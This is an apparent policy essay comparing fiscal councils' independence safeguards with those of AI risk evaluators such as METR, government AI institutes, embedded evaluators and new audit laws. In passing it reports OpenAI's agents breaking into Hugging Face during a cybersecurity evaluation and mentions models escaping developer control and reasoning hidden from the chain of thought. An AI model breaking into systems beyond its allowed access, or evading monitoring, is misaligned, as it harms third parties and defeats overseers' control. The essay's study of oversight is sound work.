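Sweden's experience gives only weak support to the idea that recommendations lead to budget cuts. The council recommended more stimulus in May 2009, but the threat to cut its budget came about 18 months later, in response to a letter about money and status, and the government did not carry it out. Calmfors does link Borg's hostility to the council's criticism of his policies, but Calmfors was a party to the quarrel. Much of that criticism was also about accounting, missing data and unclear targets, and a council that never made recommendations could have said most of it.

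Avoiding recommendations would not have guaranteed safety either. That same winter, Hungary's parliament took away the money and staff of a council that mainly did forecasting, costing and checks on fiscal rules. In 2025 the US Commissioner of Labor Statistics lost her job over employment figures that contained no advice.

In Sweden, the disputed recommendation may even have helped the council survive. Opposition parties had expected the council to support a centre-right agenda, but it told a centre-right government to spend more in a recession. Calmfors says this conflict established the council's credibility, and that all parties now support the council. He also calls this luck. If the council had agreed with Borg on the same evidence, it would have seemed to confirm the opposition's suspicions, however good its reasons.

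The recommendations probably affected the council's remit more than its funding, since the 2011 settlement put less emphasis on the area in which the council had most openly disagreed with the government. Calmfors still wants the council to advise, and in 2025 he called for it to have a clear remit to recommend future fiscal policy. But he also wanted it to answer to parliament and thought a multi-year budget could reduce the pressure on it.

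## How far legal safeguards explain independence in practice

Legal protection varies widely among the best-known fiscal councils and is a poor guide to how independent they have been in practice. The table gives the main rules for five councils already covered and for the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB). Dashes mark missing details.

| Council | Who appoints | Term | Removal | Budget | Access right | Advice |
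|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | Speaker and President pro tempore, jointly | Four years, renewable without limit | At will, by either chamber | Yearly vote of Congress | Any agency material the director finds necessary | None, by custom |
| OBR | Chancellor, with MPs' consent | Five years, at most two terms | For cause, with MPs' consent | The Treasury decides | Government information it reasonably requires | None, under the Act and the Charter |
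| Canada, since 2017 | Cabinet, with both chambers' approval | Seven years, up to 14 in total | For cause, at both chambers' request | Separate line that both Speakers approve | Information the mandate requires, with five exceptions | None |
| Hungary, 2009–10 | Parliament, from three officials' nominees | Nine years, once | For cause, by parliament | Yearly vote of parliament | Any data needed, within two weeks | Mainly estimates and rule checks |
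| Sweden | Government | – | – | Government, with a cross-party understanding since 2011 | – | Recommendations allowed |
| Netherlands | Government | Seven years, once | Special rule in a 1947 act | Ministry's budget | By practice; a 2025 bill would add a legal right | None |

Hungary's first council had the longest terms of the six and the only deadline for data, yet parliament dismantled it within two years. The CBO's director has the weakest tenure, but Congress has not dismissed one in more than 50 years. Strong tenure is therefore neither enough to keep a council independent nor always necessary. Six councils are too few to measure how much the law contributes. They are also councils that people write about, so the table would probably miss an obscure one that quietly stopped publishing awkward figures.

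### The Dutch bureau inside a ministry

The Dutch Centraal Planbureau (CPB) has operated since 1945 and is part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs. In 2020 it had 125 staff and a budget of $16.8 million, the second largest after the CBO's among the councils whose budgets the OECD lists. It produces the government's official economic forecasts and also estimates the cost of opposition parties' election programmes.

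The CPB's independence rests mainly on instructions that the prime minister issued in 2012 with the cabinet's agreement. Under these instructions, published in the official gazette as *Aanwijzingen voor de Planbureaus* (Staatscourant, 2012), ministers may not tell the bureau which research methods to use or what to write in its reports. The minister otherwise has authority over its policy, finances and staff, and may give any instruction that the text does not exclude. Because the instructions are not an act of parliament, a later prime minister could presumably change them in the same way. They still apply, and the cabinet discussed the CPB's latest work programme under them, according to *Hoofdlijnen werkprogramma 2026* (2026) from PBL, the CPB's environmental counterpart.

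The 1947 act adds little to the independence of the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB). It mostly concerns the Central Economic Plan, the bureau's yearly forecast, although it also has its own rule on appointing and dismissing the director. In 2012 the government planned to replace that rule with the ordinary one for senior civil servants.

The CPB's director serves a single seven-year term and can hire researchers freely, according to the bureau's memo *Onafhankelijkheid* (2018). The bureau publishes every study that a ministry requests within 20 days of finishing it, and a ministry that wants a delay must give the director its reasons. If results leak, the bureau can publish the whole study immediately. A minister therefore cannot suppress an unwelcome study or release only the favourable parts.

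The 2012 instructions let the responsible minister name work that the director must include in the research programme, within reason. A minister could use that power to fill analysts' time with harmless projects without changing the content of any report. The memo nevertheless says that ministries cannot influence the programme, because the director sets it after hearing the cabinet's views.

The bureau's funding depends on custom too. At most 20% may come from outside work, so that the bureau does not have to please clients, and the rest must come from the state budget. The ministry keeps the core budget nearly constant over long periods and does not tie it to particular studies. However, this is no guarantee against cuts, according to the explanatory note to the instructions.

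### How the bureau costs its minister's opponents

Before a parliamentary election, the CPB offers to estimate how each party's programme would affect the budget and the economy. A participating party submits a list of measures, and the bureau calculates their effects and lets the party check the results for factual errors. According to the CPB's *Startnotitie Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028*, the bureau does not disclose which parties are taking part during this process. Analysts may belong to a party, but they must declare their membership, which managers consider when assigning work.

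Ten parties took part in the CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025), the twelfth edition. The SP, FvD and PVV declined, according to Jaspers's critical column *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau* (2025). The CPB assesses the measures that parties submit, which may differ from their published programmes. A party can therefore leave an expensive promise out of its submission and still campaign on it.

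Parties can also ask the bureau for confidential estimates between elections. An opposition party could ask how much a new wealth tax would raise without the minister learning of the request, and drop the idea if the estimate is lower than it hoped. Once the party uses the result in public debate, confidentiality ends and the bureau publishes the analysis. This gives opposition parties a practical reason to defend the bureau, even though it belongs to a ministry run by their opponents.

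Coalition government probably strengthens that reason. Dutch governments are always coalitions, and responsibility for economic policy is spread across several ministries, as the CPB (2003) noted in a self-assessment. The finance minister is responsible for the budget, but the minister of economic affairs is responsible for the bureau, so the minister with the most to lose from a bad forecast does not control the forecaster. The bureau's forecasts also set the framework for political negotiations over the budget, according to the CPB Review Committee's *Focusing on quality* (2010). A party that discredited them would have to find other figures that its coalition partners trusted.

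The bureau does publish criticism of the government. In September 2024 it and two sister bureaus criticised the cabinet for paying for immediate improvements with cuts that could harm future prosperity, and said many of the plans were too vague to calculate (NL Times, *Dutch government too focused on short term, planning offices warn*, 2024). That comes close to advice, but the bureaus did not say what the cabinet should do instead. In February 2026, CPB and PBL's *Analyse Coalitieakkoord 2026-2030* (2026) gave the new coalition's agreement the same kind of budgetary analysis that the parties had received before the election.

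Overvest, Meijerink and Messelink (2022), in *Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025*, found that parties, ministries and the media broadly valued the CPB's costings. The CPB ran that evaluation itself, but the parties' continued participation also suggests that they value the costings. Appointments have been more contentious. After an argument over the choice of a new director, one member told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that every MP supported the bureau's independence, but also complained about the economists who had joined the argument.

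Custom does not protect every research body in the Netherlands. The CPB wrote its 2018 memo after a controversy over the independence of the WODC, a research centre within the justice ministry. The controversy led to several inquiries. The WODC worked in the same political culture as the CPB, but the 2012 instructions did not cover it. This suggests that a written ban on interference helps even where customs are strong, but the evidence is weak because the WODC's relationship with its ministry also differed from the CPB's in other ways.

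The Netherlands is moving some of the bureau's protection into law. On 18 September 2025 the lower house (Tweede Kamer) passed the *Implementatiewet herziene Europese begrotingsregels* (2025), a bill to implement the EU's revised budget directive. The government's proposal included a ban on taking political instructions and a guarantee of adequate and timely information.

### What the independence indices measure

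Researchers comparing more than a few councils have to score legal rules numerically. The best-known such measure is the OECD's independence index, which Lisa von Trapp and Scherie Nicol developed in 2018. The OECD updated it in 2024, using a database of 40 councils in OECD countries and one in Brazil.

The updated index has four parts, each with four questions:

- **Leadership:** appointment on merit, a defined term, a role for a different branch of government in appointments, and pay for leaders
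- **Law and money:** the legal basis, a separate budget, multi-year funding, and control over recruitment
- **Operations:** policy recommendations, freedom to set the work programme, full-time leaders, and a website
- **Information:** published operational documents, public reports, published methods, and legal means of obtaining data

Each of the 16 questions is worth one-sixteenth of the score, so having a website adds as much as a commitment to multi-year funding. None of the questions concerns dismissal, so the CBO loses no points even though either chamber can remove its director at will, and a country would not raise its score by allowing removal only for cause.

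The results are more useful for finding common gaps in the law than for ranking councils. Only 14% of councils have multi-year funding guaranteed by law, 41% have full control over recruitment within their budgets, and 54% have a separate budget line. The four large councils that produce official forecasts, including the CPB and the OBR, have the highest average score. But the CPB and the OBR both depend on a ministry for their money, so a council can score high and still have a serious weakness.

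The index is particularly weak at measuring access to information. The OECD finds no significant differences between types of council in this part of the index, yet describes access to information as a recurrent problem for both new and long-established councils. A council earns points for a legal right to information and for published reports even if a ministry regularly answers its requests late.

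Von Trapp and Nicol also identified "pinch points", moments in a council's life when politicians can put pressure on it. The first is the founding legislation, over which the council has little influence. Average scores fall at the later pinch points, when a council needs contacts in parliament and the press to resist an attack on its budget or work programme. These relationships are difficult to write into a statute, which may explain part of the fall.

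Belling's *Comparative IFI Dataset* (2019) tracks the legislation on 44 bodies in 39 countries until the end of 2018 and scores their formal independence separately from their expertise. Because it records changes over time, researchers can compare a country before and after a reform, including Hungary, for which it lists two bodies. Like the IMF's dataset, however, it records only legal provisions.

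Surveys of audit offices come closer to measuring practice. The OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions* describes a 2023 survey of 166 audit offices, in which the average score fell for the third consecutive time, to 73 out of 100. The score for legal frameworks fell two points to 66, while the score for financial and administrative autonomy fell four points. Many offices also reported that their access to information had gone from "mostly" available to "limited". Audit offices do different work from fiscal councils, but these figures suggest that independence in practice can weaken faster than the legal framework that protects it.

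### Studies of forecasts, deficits and borrowing costs

Other researchers ask whether countries with fiscal councils have better results. Most compare many countries over several years and try to separate the council's effect from other influences. The OECD summarises the main findings:

- Debrun and Kinda (2014) found better fiscal outcomes only with well-designed councils. The features that mattered included independence, visibility in public debate, a mandate to monitor fiscal rules, and a role in producing or assessing forecasts.
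- Beetsma and co-authors (2018) studied a broad set of EU countries. They associated an independent council with more accurate forecasts, less optimism and better compliance with fiscal rules.
- Beetsma and co-authors (2023) linked better budget outcomes to highly influential councils that produce or evaluate economic forecasts.
- The network of EU fiscal councils (2023) linked adequate resources, timely information, independence and media visibility to greater compliance with the rules.

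The network represents the councils it studied, so its result needs independent confirmation. The evidence on forecasts is more convincing than the rest because councils affect forecasts more directly. A council checks a growth forecast, and a year or two later anyone can compare it with actual growth. Deficits also depend on elections, recessions and wars.

Visibility is also harder to interpret than a legal rule. A council that appears often in the news may restrain the government, or journalists may quote it because the government already takes it seriously. Comparisons of the strongest designs also rely on few countries. According to the IMF data that Curtice and colleagues cite, only four countries use their councils' forecasts in the budget, so anything unusual about one of them could change the result.

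The largest estimates are for borrowing costs. Afonso and Jalles (2019), in *Fiscal Rules and Government Financing Costs*, studied how government bond spreads responded to fiscal rules in 34 advanced and 19 emerging economies from 1980 to 2016. A spread is the extra interest a government pays compared with a safer borrower. Fiscal rules reduced spreads by about 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points, mainly in the advanced economies.

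The Resolution Foundation's estimate that Britain saves £37–55 billion a year uses the same range, and Curtice and colleagues list this paper among their three sources. But Afonso and Jalles's headline figure measures the effect of fiscal rules, whether or not a council monitors them. They also find that monitoring outside government reduces spreads, which supports the case for councils but doesn't show that they account for the whole saving. If the OBR accounted for a quarter of it, for example, its share would be about £9–14 billion a year.

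### Why careful countries adopt stronger councils

These comparisons are all difficult because governments choose their councils. A government that already dislikes borrowing gives up little by creating a strong council, since it expects to meet its targets and the council's approval makes its promises more believable. But if a government plans to borrow heavily, it has good reason to create a weak council or none.

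If careful countries are more likely to adopt strong councils, there can be a strong correlation between councils and low deficits even if councils have no effect. In a hypothetical group of twenty countries, ten are careful and run deficits of 1% of GDP, while ten are careless and run deficits of 3%. Nine of the careful countries adopt a strong council, but only one of the careless ones does. The average deficit is then 1.2% in countries with a strong council and 2.8% in the others. This gap of 1.6 percentage points arises entirely because the careful countries were more likely to adopt one.

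Afonso and Jalles found that fiscal rules reduced borrowing costs in the more fiscally responsible countries. This finding fits this explanation, but it also fits a more favourable one, in which rules work but lower borrowing costs only where investors expect the government to comply. Either way, a fiscally careless government that copies another country's statute should not expect the same reduction in borrowing costs.

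A crisis can also distort the comparison. Spain created its fiscal council in 2013, when its deficits were high and EU law required an independent body. Spain's large deficit would make councils look harmful in a simple comparison between countries. Comparing Spain before and after 2013 could credit the council with an improvement that would have come with economic recovery anyway.

Rules imposed from outside should help to separate cause from effect, because countries then adopt councils whether or not they value fiscal restraint. EU law provides only a partial test, because governments had to create a council but could decide how strong to make it. Spain, for example, chose a broad mandate and a fairly large staff. Comparing a country before and after it changes its law controls for lasting national differences, such as a long tradition of low debt, but not for a change in attitudes that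 led to both the new law and a lower deficit.

The statistical evidence suggests that councils probably make forecasts more honest, and that those with staff, data and a public voice probably do more good than those without. None of these results isolates the effect of a particular safeguard, such as removal only for cause, and the OECD's index could not be used to test that one because it omits dismissal rules.

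### The arithmetic of terms

A longer term makes a post less likely to become vacant under any one government. If a government lasts four years, officials always serve full terms and expiry dates are spread evenly over time, the chance that a seven-year post becomes vacant under that government is 4/7, or 57%. For a 15-year post, such as the US Comptroller General's, it is 4/15, or 27%.

On average, a government that fills the post does so halfway through its four years. The appointee then serves two more years under that government and the rest of the term under its successors. The table applies this to five term lengths, and its third column also counts the governments that never get to make an appointment.

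| Term | Chance that a four-year government fills the post | Average time that the government faces its own appointee | Average time that the appointee serves afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 100% | 2 years | 2 years |
| 5 years | 80% | 1.6 years | 3 years |
| 7 years | 57% | 1.1 years | 5 years |
| 9 years | 44% | 0.9 years | 7 years |
| 15 years | 27% | 0.5 years | 13 years |

A longer term makes it less likely that a government is assessed by someone it chose, as its supporters intend. But it does not reduce the total time that loyal appointees spend in office. If every government appoints a loyalist whenever it can, a four-year government has a 4/7 chance of filling a seven-year post, so it gets four years of a loyal appointee on average. With a 15-year post, the chance falls to 4/15, but the average is still four years. The longer term makes capture rarer but longer-lasting,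 and moves most of the harm to later governments.

Real appointment calendars differ from these assumptions. The CBO director's term, for instance, always expires just after the midterm elections. A party that governs for eight years is certain to fill a seven-year post at least once, and has a 53% chance of filling a 15-year one. Early departures further weaken the protection that long terms provide. When the OBR's chair resigned in December 2025, the sitting government got to choose a successor, which it would not have done if the chair had served a full term.

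A board limits a government's control over appointments less than it seems to. On a three-member board with five-year terms, such as the one that runs the OBR's forecasts, each seat has an 80% chance of coming up for appointment during a four-year government, so the government fills or renews 2.4 seats on average. If the terms are evenly staggered, a seat comes up every 20 months, and the government always chooses a majority of the board, with two seats 60% of the time and all three 40% of the time.

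If all three terms expired together, the government would still fill 2.4 seats on average, but it would have an 80% chance of filling all three and a 20% chance of filling none. Staggering mainly preserves experience and delays the point at which the government has appointed a majority, since the second seat comes up on average about two and a half years into its term. Longer terms do more to prevent a majority. With staggered nine-year terms, a seat comes up every three years, so a four-year government has only a one-in-three chance of filling two of the three seats.

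These figures assume that a government's wish to appoint a loyalist is fixed, but stronger tenure may increase it. A minister who can dismiss an official at any time need not worry much about whom to appoint. If the official will stay for 15 years, the appointment is the minister's only opportunity to influence the office, which gives the minister more reason to choose a loyalist.

Since the 1980s, many countries have passed laws to protect their central banks from politicians. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) used biographies, press coverage and expert opinion to judge why governments chose particular governors. It found that political appointments became more common over the same period, particularly after those reforms. These appointments were associated with less independence in practice and worse economic results. The reforms need not have caused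 the increase, since the same governments may have wanted both the reforms and loyal governors for other reasons. But the pattern is what one would expect if politicians began to influence central banks through appointments rather than dismissals.

A veto over appointments, held by a body that the government does not control, can reduce the total years of loyal service, which a longer term cannot do. If that body blocks half the loyalists and neutral candidates replace them, the average falls from four years of loyal service per government to two, whatever the length of the term.

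## How independent today's assessors of AI risk are

No public office appears to have the standing task of checking or re-estimating developers' figures for the probability of catastrophic harm. The closest equivalents are three government offices, in Britain, the United States and the EU, and METR, a non-profit evaluator in California. The heads of the three government offices can all be appointed and dismissed without a second body's consent.

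The British and American offices mainly test what models can do, which is different from scoring their risk. In 2024 they jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It completed 90% of non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of apprentice-level ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. A risk score would also require estimates of how many people would try to misuse the model, how often safeguards would stop them and how much damage a successful attack would do.

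### Offices inside governments

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which appoints its leaders and funds it. The institute has no statute of its own, so no law fixes its head's term, lists grounds for dismissal or protects its budget. Developers voluntarily let it test their models, often before release. It publishes many of its findings, but no law requires it to. The institute describes its work as a secondary check and does not certify any model as safe.

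The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is in a similar position. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. CAISI's predecessor relied on voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In April 2026 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would be CAISI's new director. The law does not appear to give him a fixed term, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* such a term might not protect the head of an executive agency from removal.

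The British and US governments have already changed the remits of their AI safety institutes by announcement. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Secretary dropped "safety" from the American institute's name. Neither change needed a vote in the legislature, whereas a change to the Congressional Budget Office's duties would.

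President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to give the US government early access to their models. The review is voluntary and lasts 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The framework for these reviews was still confidential in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it. While the rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have followed them or given a developer special treatment.

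The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission, of which the Office is part, can require access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the Congressional Budget Office nor Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer can penalise a department that withholds data.

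The Office is also the public body closest to the job of an AI risk scoring office. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks and to report their assessments to the Office. Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate models, but doesn't require it to re-estimate those probabilities or publish its results. Its head is a Commission official, its money comes through the Commission, and it has to promote the European AI industry as well as police it. It is therefore better protected from developers than from the politicians who run the Commission.

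### METR's access and publication terms

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, takes no payment for its risk assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens, which let METR use their models. A developer therefore has no fee to withhold, but it can threaten to end METR's access.

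METR can assess a publicly available model without anyone's permission, as it did with several from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It has had to accept conditions to examine an unreleased model or a developer's internal records. METR (2026) said in its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Anthropic announced more generous terms in October 2026. In the table, "chain of thought" means the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

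| Assessment | What METR could examine | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, March 2025 | The model, without the company's involvement | METR |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Developers' most capable internal models, raw chains of thought and confidential information | METR wrote the report; developers approved any disclosure of non-public information |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version and raw chains of thought | OpenAI had to approve the post |
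| Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, with some exceptions | METR; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |

OpenAI's right to approve METR's post may not have changed the content, but readers cannot tell what METR would have written without it. The same problem arises with a fiscal council that may be censoring itself. METR did at least disclose that OpenAI had this right.

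METR also depended on the developer when it investigated a serious incident. In August 2026 it reported on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR documented the incident with Redwood Research, another non-profit, and then began investigating incidents at Anthropic. METR has no legal power to demand a developer's internal records, so it needs the cooperation of the companies it investigates.

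METR has also come close to giving a second opinion on a developer's risk estimate. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with catastrophic risk from models automating research and development. It published its original review along with an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised a further review if other changes materially affected its opinions. Readers could therefore compare the two reviews, which they can rarely do when a finance ministry and a fiscal council settle a disagreement in private. But METR was reviewing an argument that Anthropic had written, whereas a scoring office could start with its own list of ways a model might cause a catastrophe.

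### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. A few days later, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depended on their findings. They also wanted each developer to host several organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differed.

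Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report that draws on Reuters.

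The last exception could matter for safety. If an architecture lets a model do much of its reasoning without writing it out, the chain of thought is a weaker guide to what the model is doing. An evaluator who cannot see the architecture may find it hard to judge how far to trust the chain of thought. Reuters' sources said more generally that information a developer considers valuable intellectual property can also be relevant to risk.

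Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted material (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). This safeguard is useful because a developer that abuses redactions risks a public complaint. Anthropic started from a different position, as Reuters had reported earlier that week that both it and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

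Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier can publish without its approval, subject to redactions, but do not have METR's employee-like access. The lowest tier, whose evaluators need approval to publish, includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review.

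Anthropic had already named Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator in September, and it pays Accenture directly. Tom's Guide points out that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, which seems to breach the open letter's condition on other commercial business. Anthropic itself says evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can probably meet that standard because it has so many other clients, but it could still lose business if it angers Anthropic.

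OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September, because they did not provide employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman pledged. Mowshowitz hoped that this first phase would lead to the fuller access Altman had promised.

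Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which appears to be a repost of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which might help, though employees would still have to trust that the interviews stayed private.

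### The audit laws of 2026

Illinois is the only US state that requires developers to undergo independent audits of this kind. Under its new law, SB 315, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer chooses and pays the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, the auditor must have no other financial interest in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the result.

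The rules on access are fairly strong. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. The law also requires developers to maintain an anonymous internal reporting process for employees and give those who use it monthly updates (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, a summary of the audit and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

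The Illinois audit checks compliance, not the size of the risk. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with its section on frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' plans for managing catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to estimate the yearly probability of a catastrophe before each release and send the figure to its board. It estimates one in 10,000 and sends the figure on time. An auditor could confirm that the developer had followed its framework without asking whether the true probability was closer to one in 1,000. Developers must also send assessments of catastrophic risk to state officials, but that requirement alone does not ensure that the officials check them.

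California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither requires AI developers to hire one. The first, SB 813, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The law allows these organizations to charge the companies they assess market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). They must remain free from the assessed company's control, and the agency must develop procedures for suspending or removing those with conflicts of interest.

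A designated organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding, but it need not report its findings about any developer. Companies also help set the standards, because the agency's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework "voluntary" and "flexible".

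The second Californian law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered auditors may not conduct audits covered by the law, and the agency can remove auditors who break the rules from the register and refer them to the state's Attorney General. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the summary mentions no duty to publish it.

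None of these laws had produced a compulsory audit by the end of 2026. Once they do, the developer will choose the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract will have a reason to avoid harsh findings. A ban on fees that depend on the result does not remove that pressure. The head of a fiscal council who hopes for reappointment faces a similar pressure.

### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026. Each company agreed to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry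 Leaders*. That text does not require the company or the auditor to publish anything.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. The companies will meet to set standards themselves. Each company could therefore choose its own auditor, agree its own method and keep the results private without breaching the accord. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

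### Why the assessors want to be close

Anthropic argues that it should embed evaluators because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, as some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and conclusions, to narrow the gap between how well it and outsiders understand its systems. METR's record supports this argument, since no outsider could have studied an unreleased model's raw chain of thought without the developer's help.

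OpenAI says it has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that the testing is open-ended and testers use their own methods. The British and US governments have their own reasons for working closely with developers and ministers. Britain's institute works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, on security risks that a private evaluator would struggle to assess. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) argues that government and companies must work together to protect critical infrastructure, and that government should partner with innovators, "not stifle them".

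These are good reasons for access, but they do not justify letting a developer also choose its assessor or approve the assessor's report. The OBR works closely with the Treasury and still decides for itself what to publish. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for a public authority with a legal right to be there, and a bank cannot replace them. METR is at Anthropic at the company's invitation, and Anthropic can end the arrangement unless their contract says otherwise.

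The table shows where each safeguard stood at the end of 2026, including legal requirements that had yet to take effect.

| Safeguard | In law | By contract or goodwill | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure tenure for the head | Ordinary staff rules for officials | – | A consent veto, a fixed term and removal only for cause at all three government offices |
| Independent choice of assessor | Illinois sets competence and independence rules; California will register auditors | Developers choose their embedded evaluators and their auditors under the accord | An independent body that assigns assessors to developers |
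| Protected funding | Illinois bans fees that depend on the result; California makes this a criterion for designation | METR refuses payment for risk assessments | A protected budget at any of the three government offices |
| Access to models and data | The EU AI Office can demand access, with fines for refusal; Illinois auditors must receive the materials they need | British and American government testing; METR's access to unreleased models | A British or US federal right to test unreleased models |
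| Freedom to publish | Illinois requires publication of an audit summary and redacted report | Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings but keeps one over SecureBio's | A duty on the three government offices to publish their assessments |
| A mandate to score risk | The EU AI Office may investigate systemic risk; Illinois auditors check compliance | METR reviews some of Anthropic's arguments about catastrophic risk | A duty to check or re-estimate developers' probabilities |

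## Which safeguards an AI risk scoring office would need most

A government could pressure an AI risk scoring office in most of the ways it could pressure a fiscal council. A developer could also withhold the evidence, because it owns the model, the test results and the records of misuse. A hypothetical case shows how the government and the developer might each react to an unwelcome score, and which safeguard would stop each reaction.

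### A disputed score

A hypothetical developer about to release a new model reports that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, but the office estimates 1 in 500. In both estimates, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. This is roughly the definition in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on federal oversight of the most capable models.

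Each side multiplies three numbers:

| | Developer | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year to misuse the model | 10 | 20 |
| Share of attempts that get past its safeguards | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that such an attempt causes a catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Yearly probability of a catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |

This calculation covers only deliberate misuse. A real one would also have to cover a model that escaped its developer's control.

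The gap between the developer's figure and the office's could decide whether the release goes ahead. The FRONTIER Act would require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $500 billion and the release would bring $600 million a year in benefits. The model would pass on the developer's figure, which gives an expected loss of $50 million a year, but fail on the office's, which gives $1 billion a year.

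If the office correctly estimated a 2% chance of a catastrophe within ten years, there would still be a 98% chance that none occurred, so waiting would not settle a dispute over the estimate. Unlike a fiscal council, the office could not build a reputation on its forecasts, so people would have to judge it by its evidence and reasoning.

### How a government could respond

The government might side with the developer because it wants the investment, uses the model in its armed forces or fears foreign competition. Fiscal councils already have safeguards against most of the ways it could then put pressure on the office.

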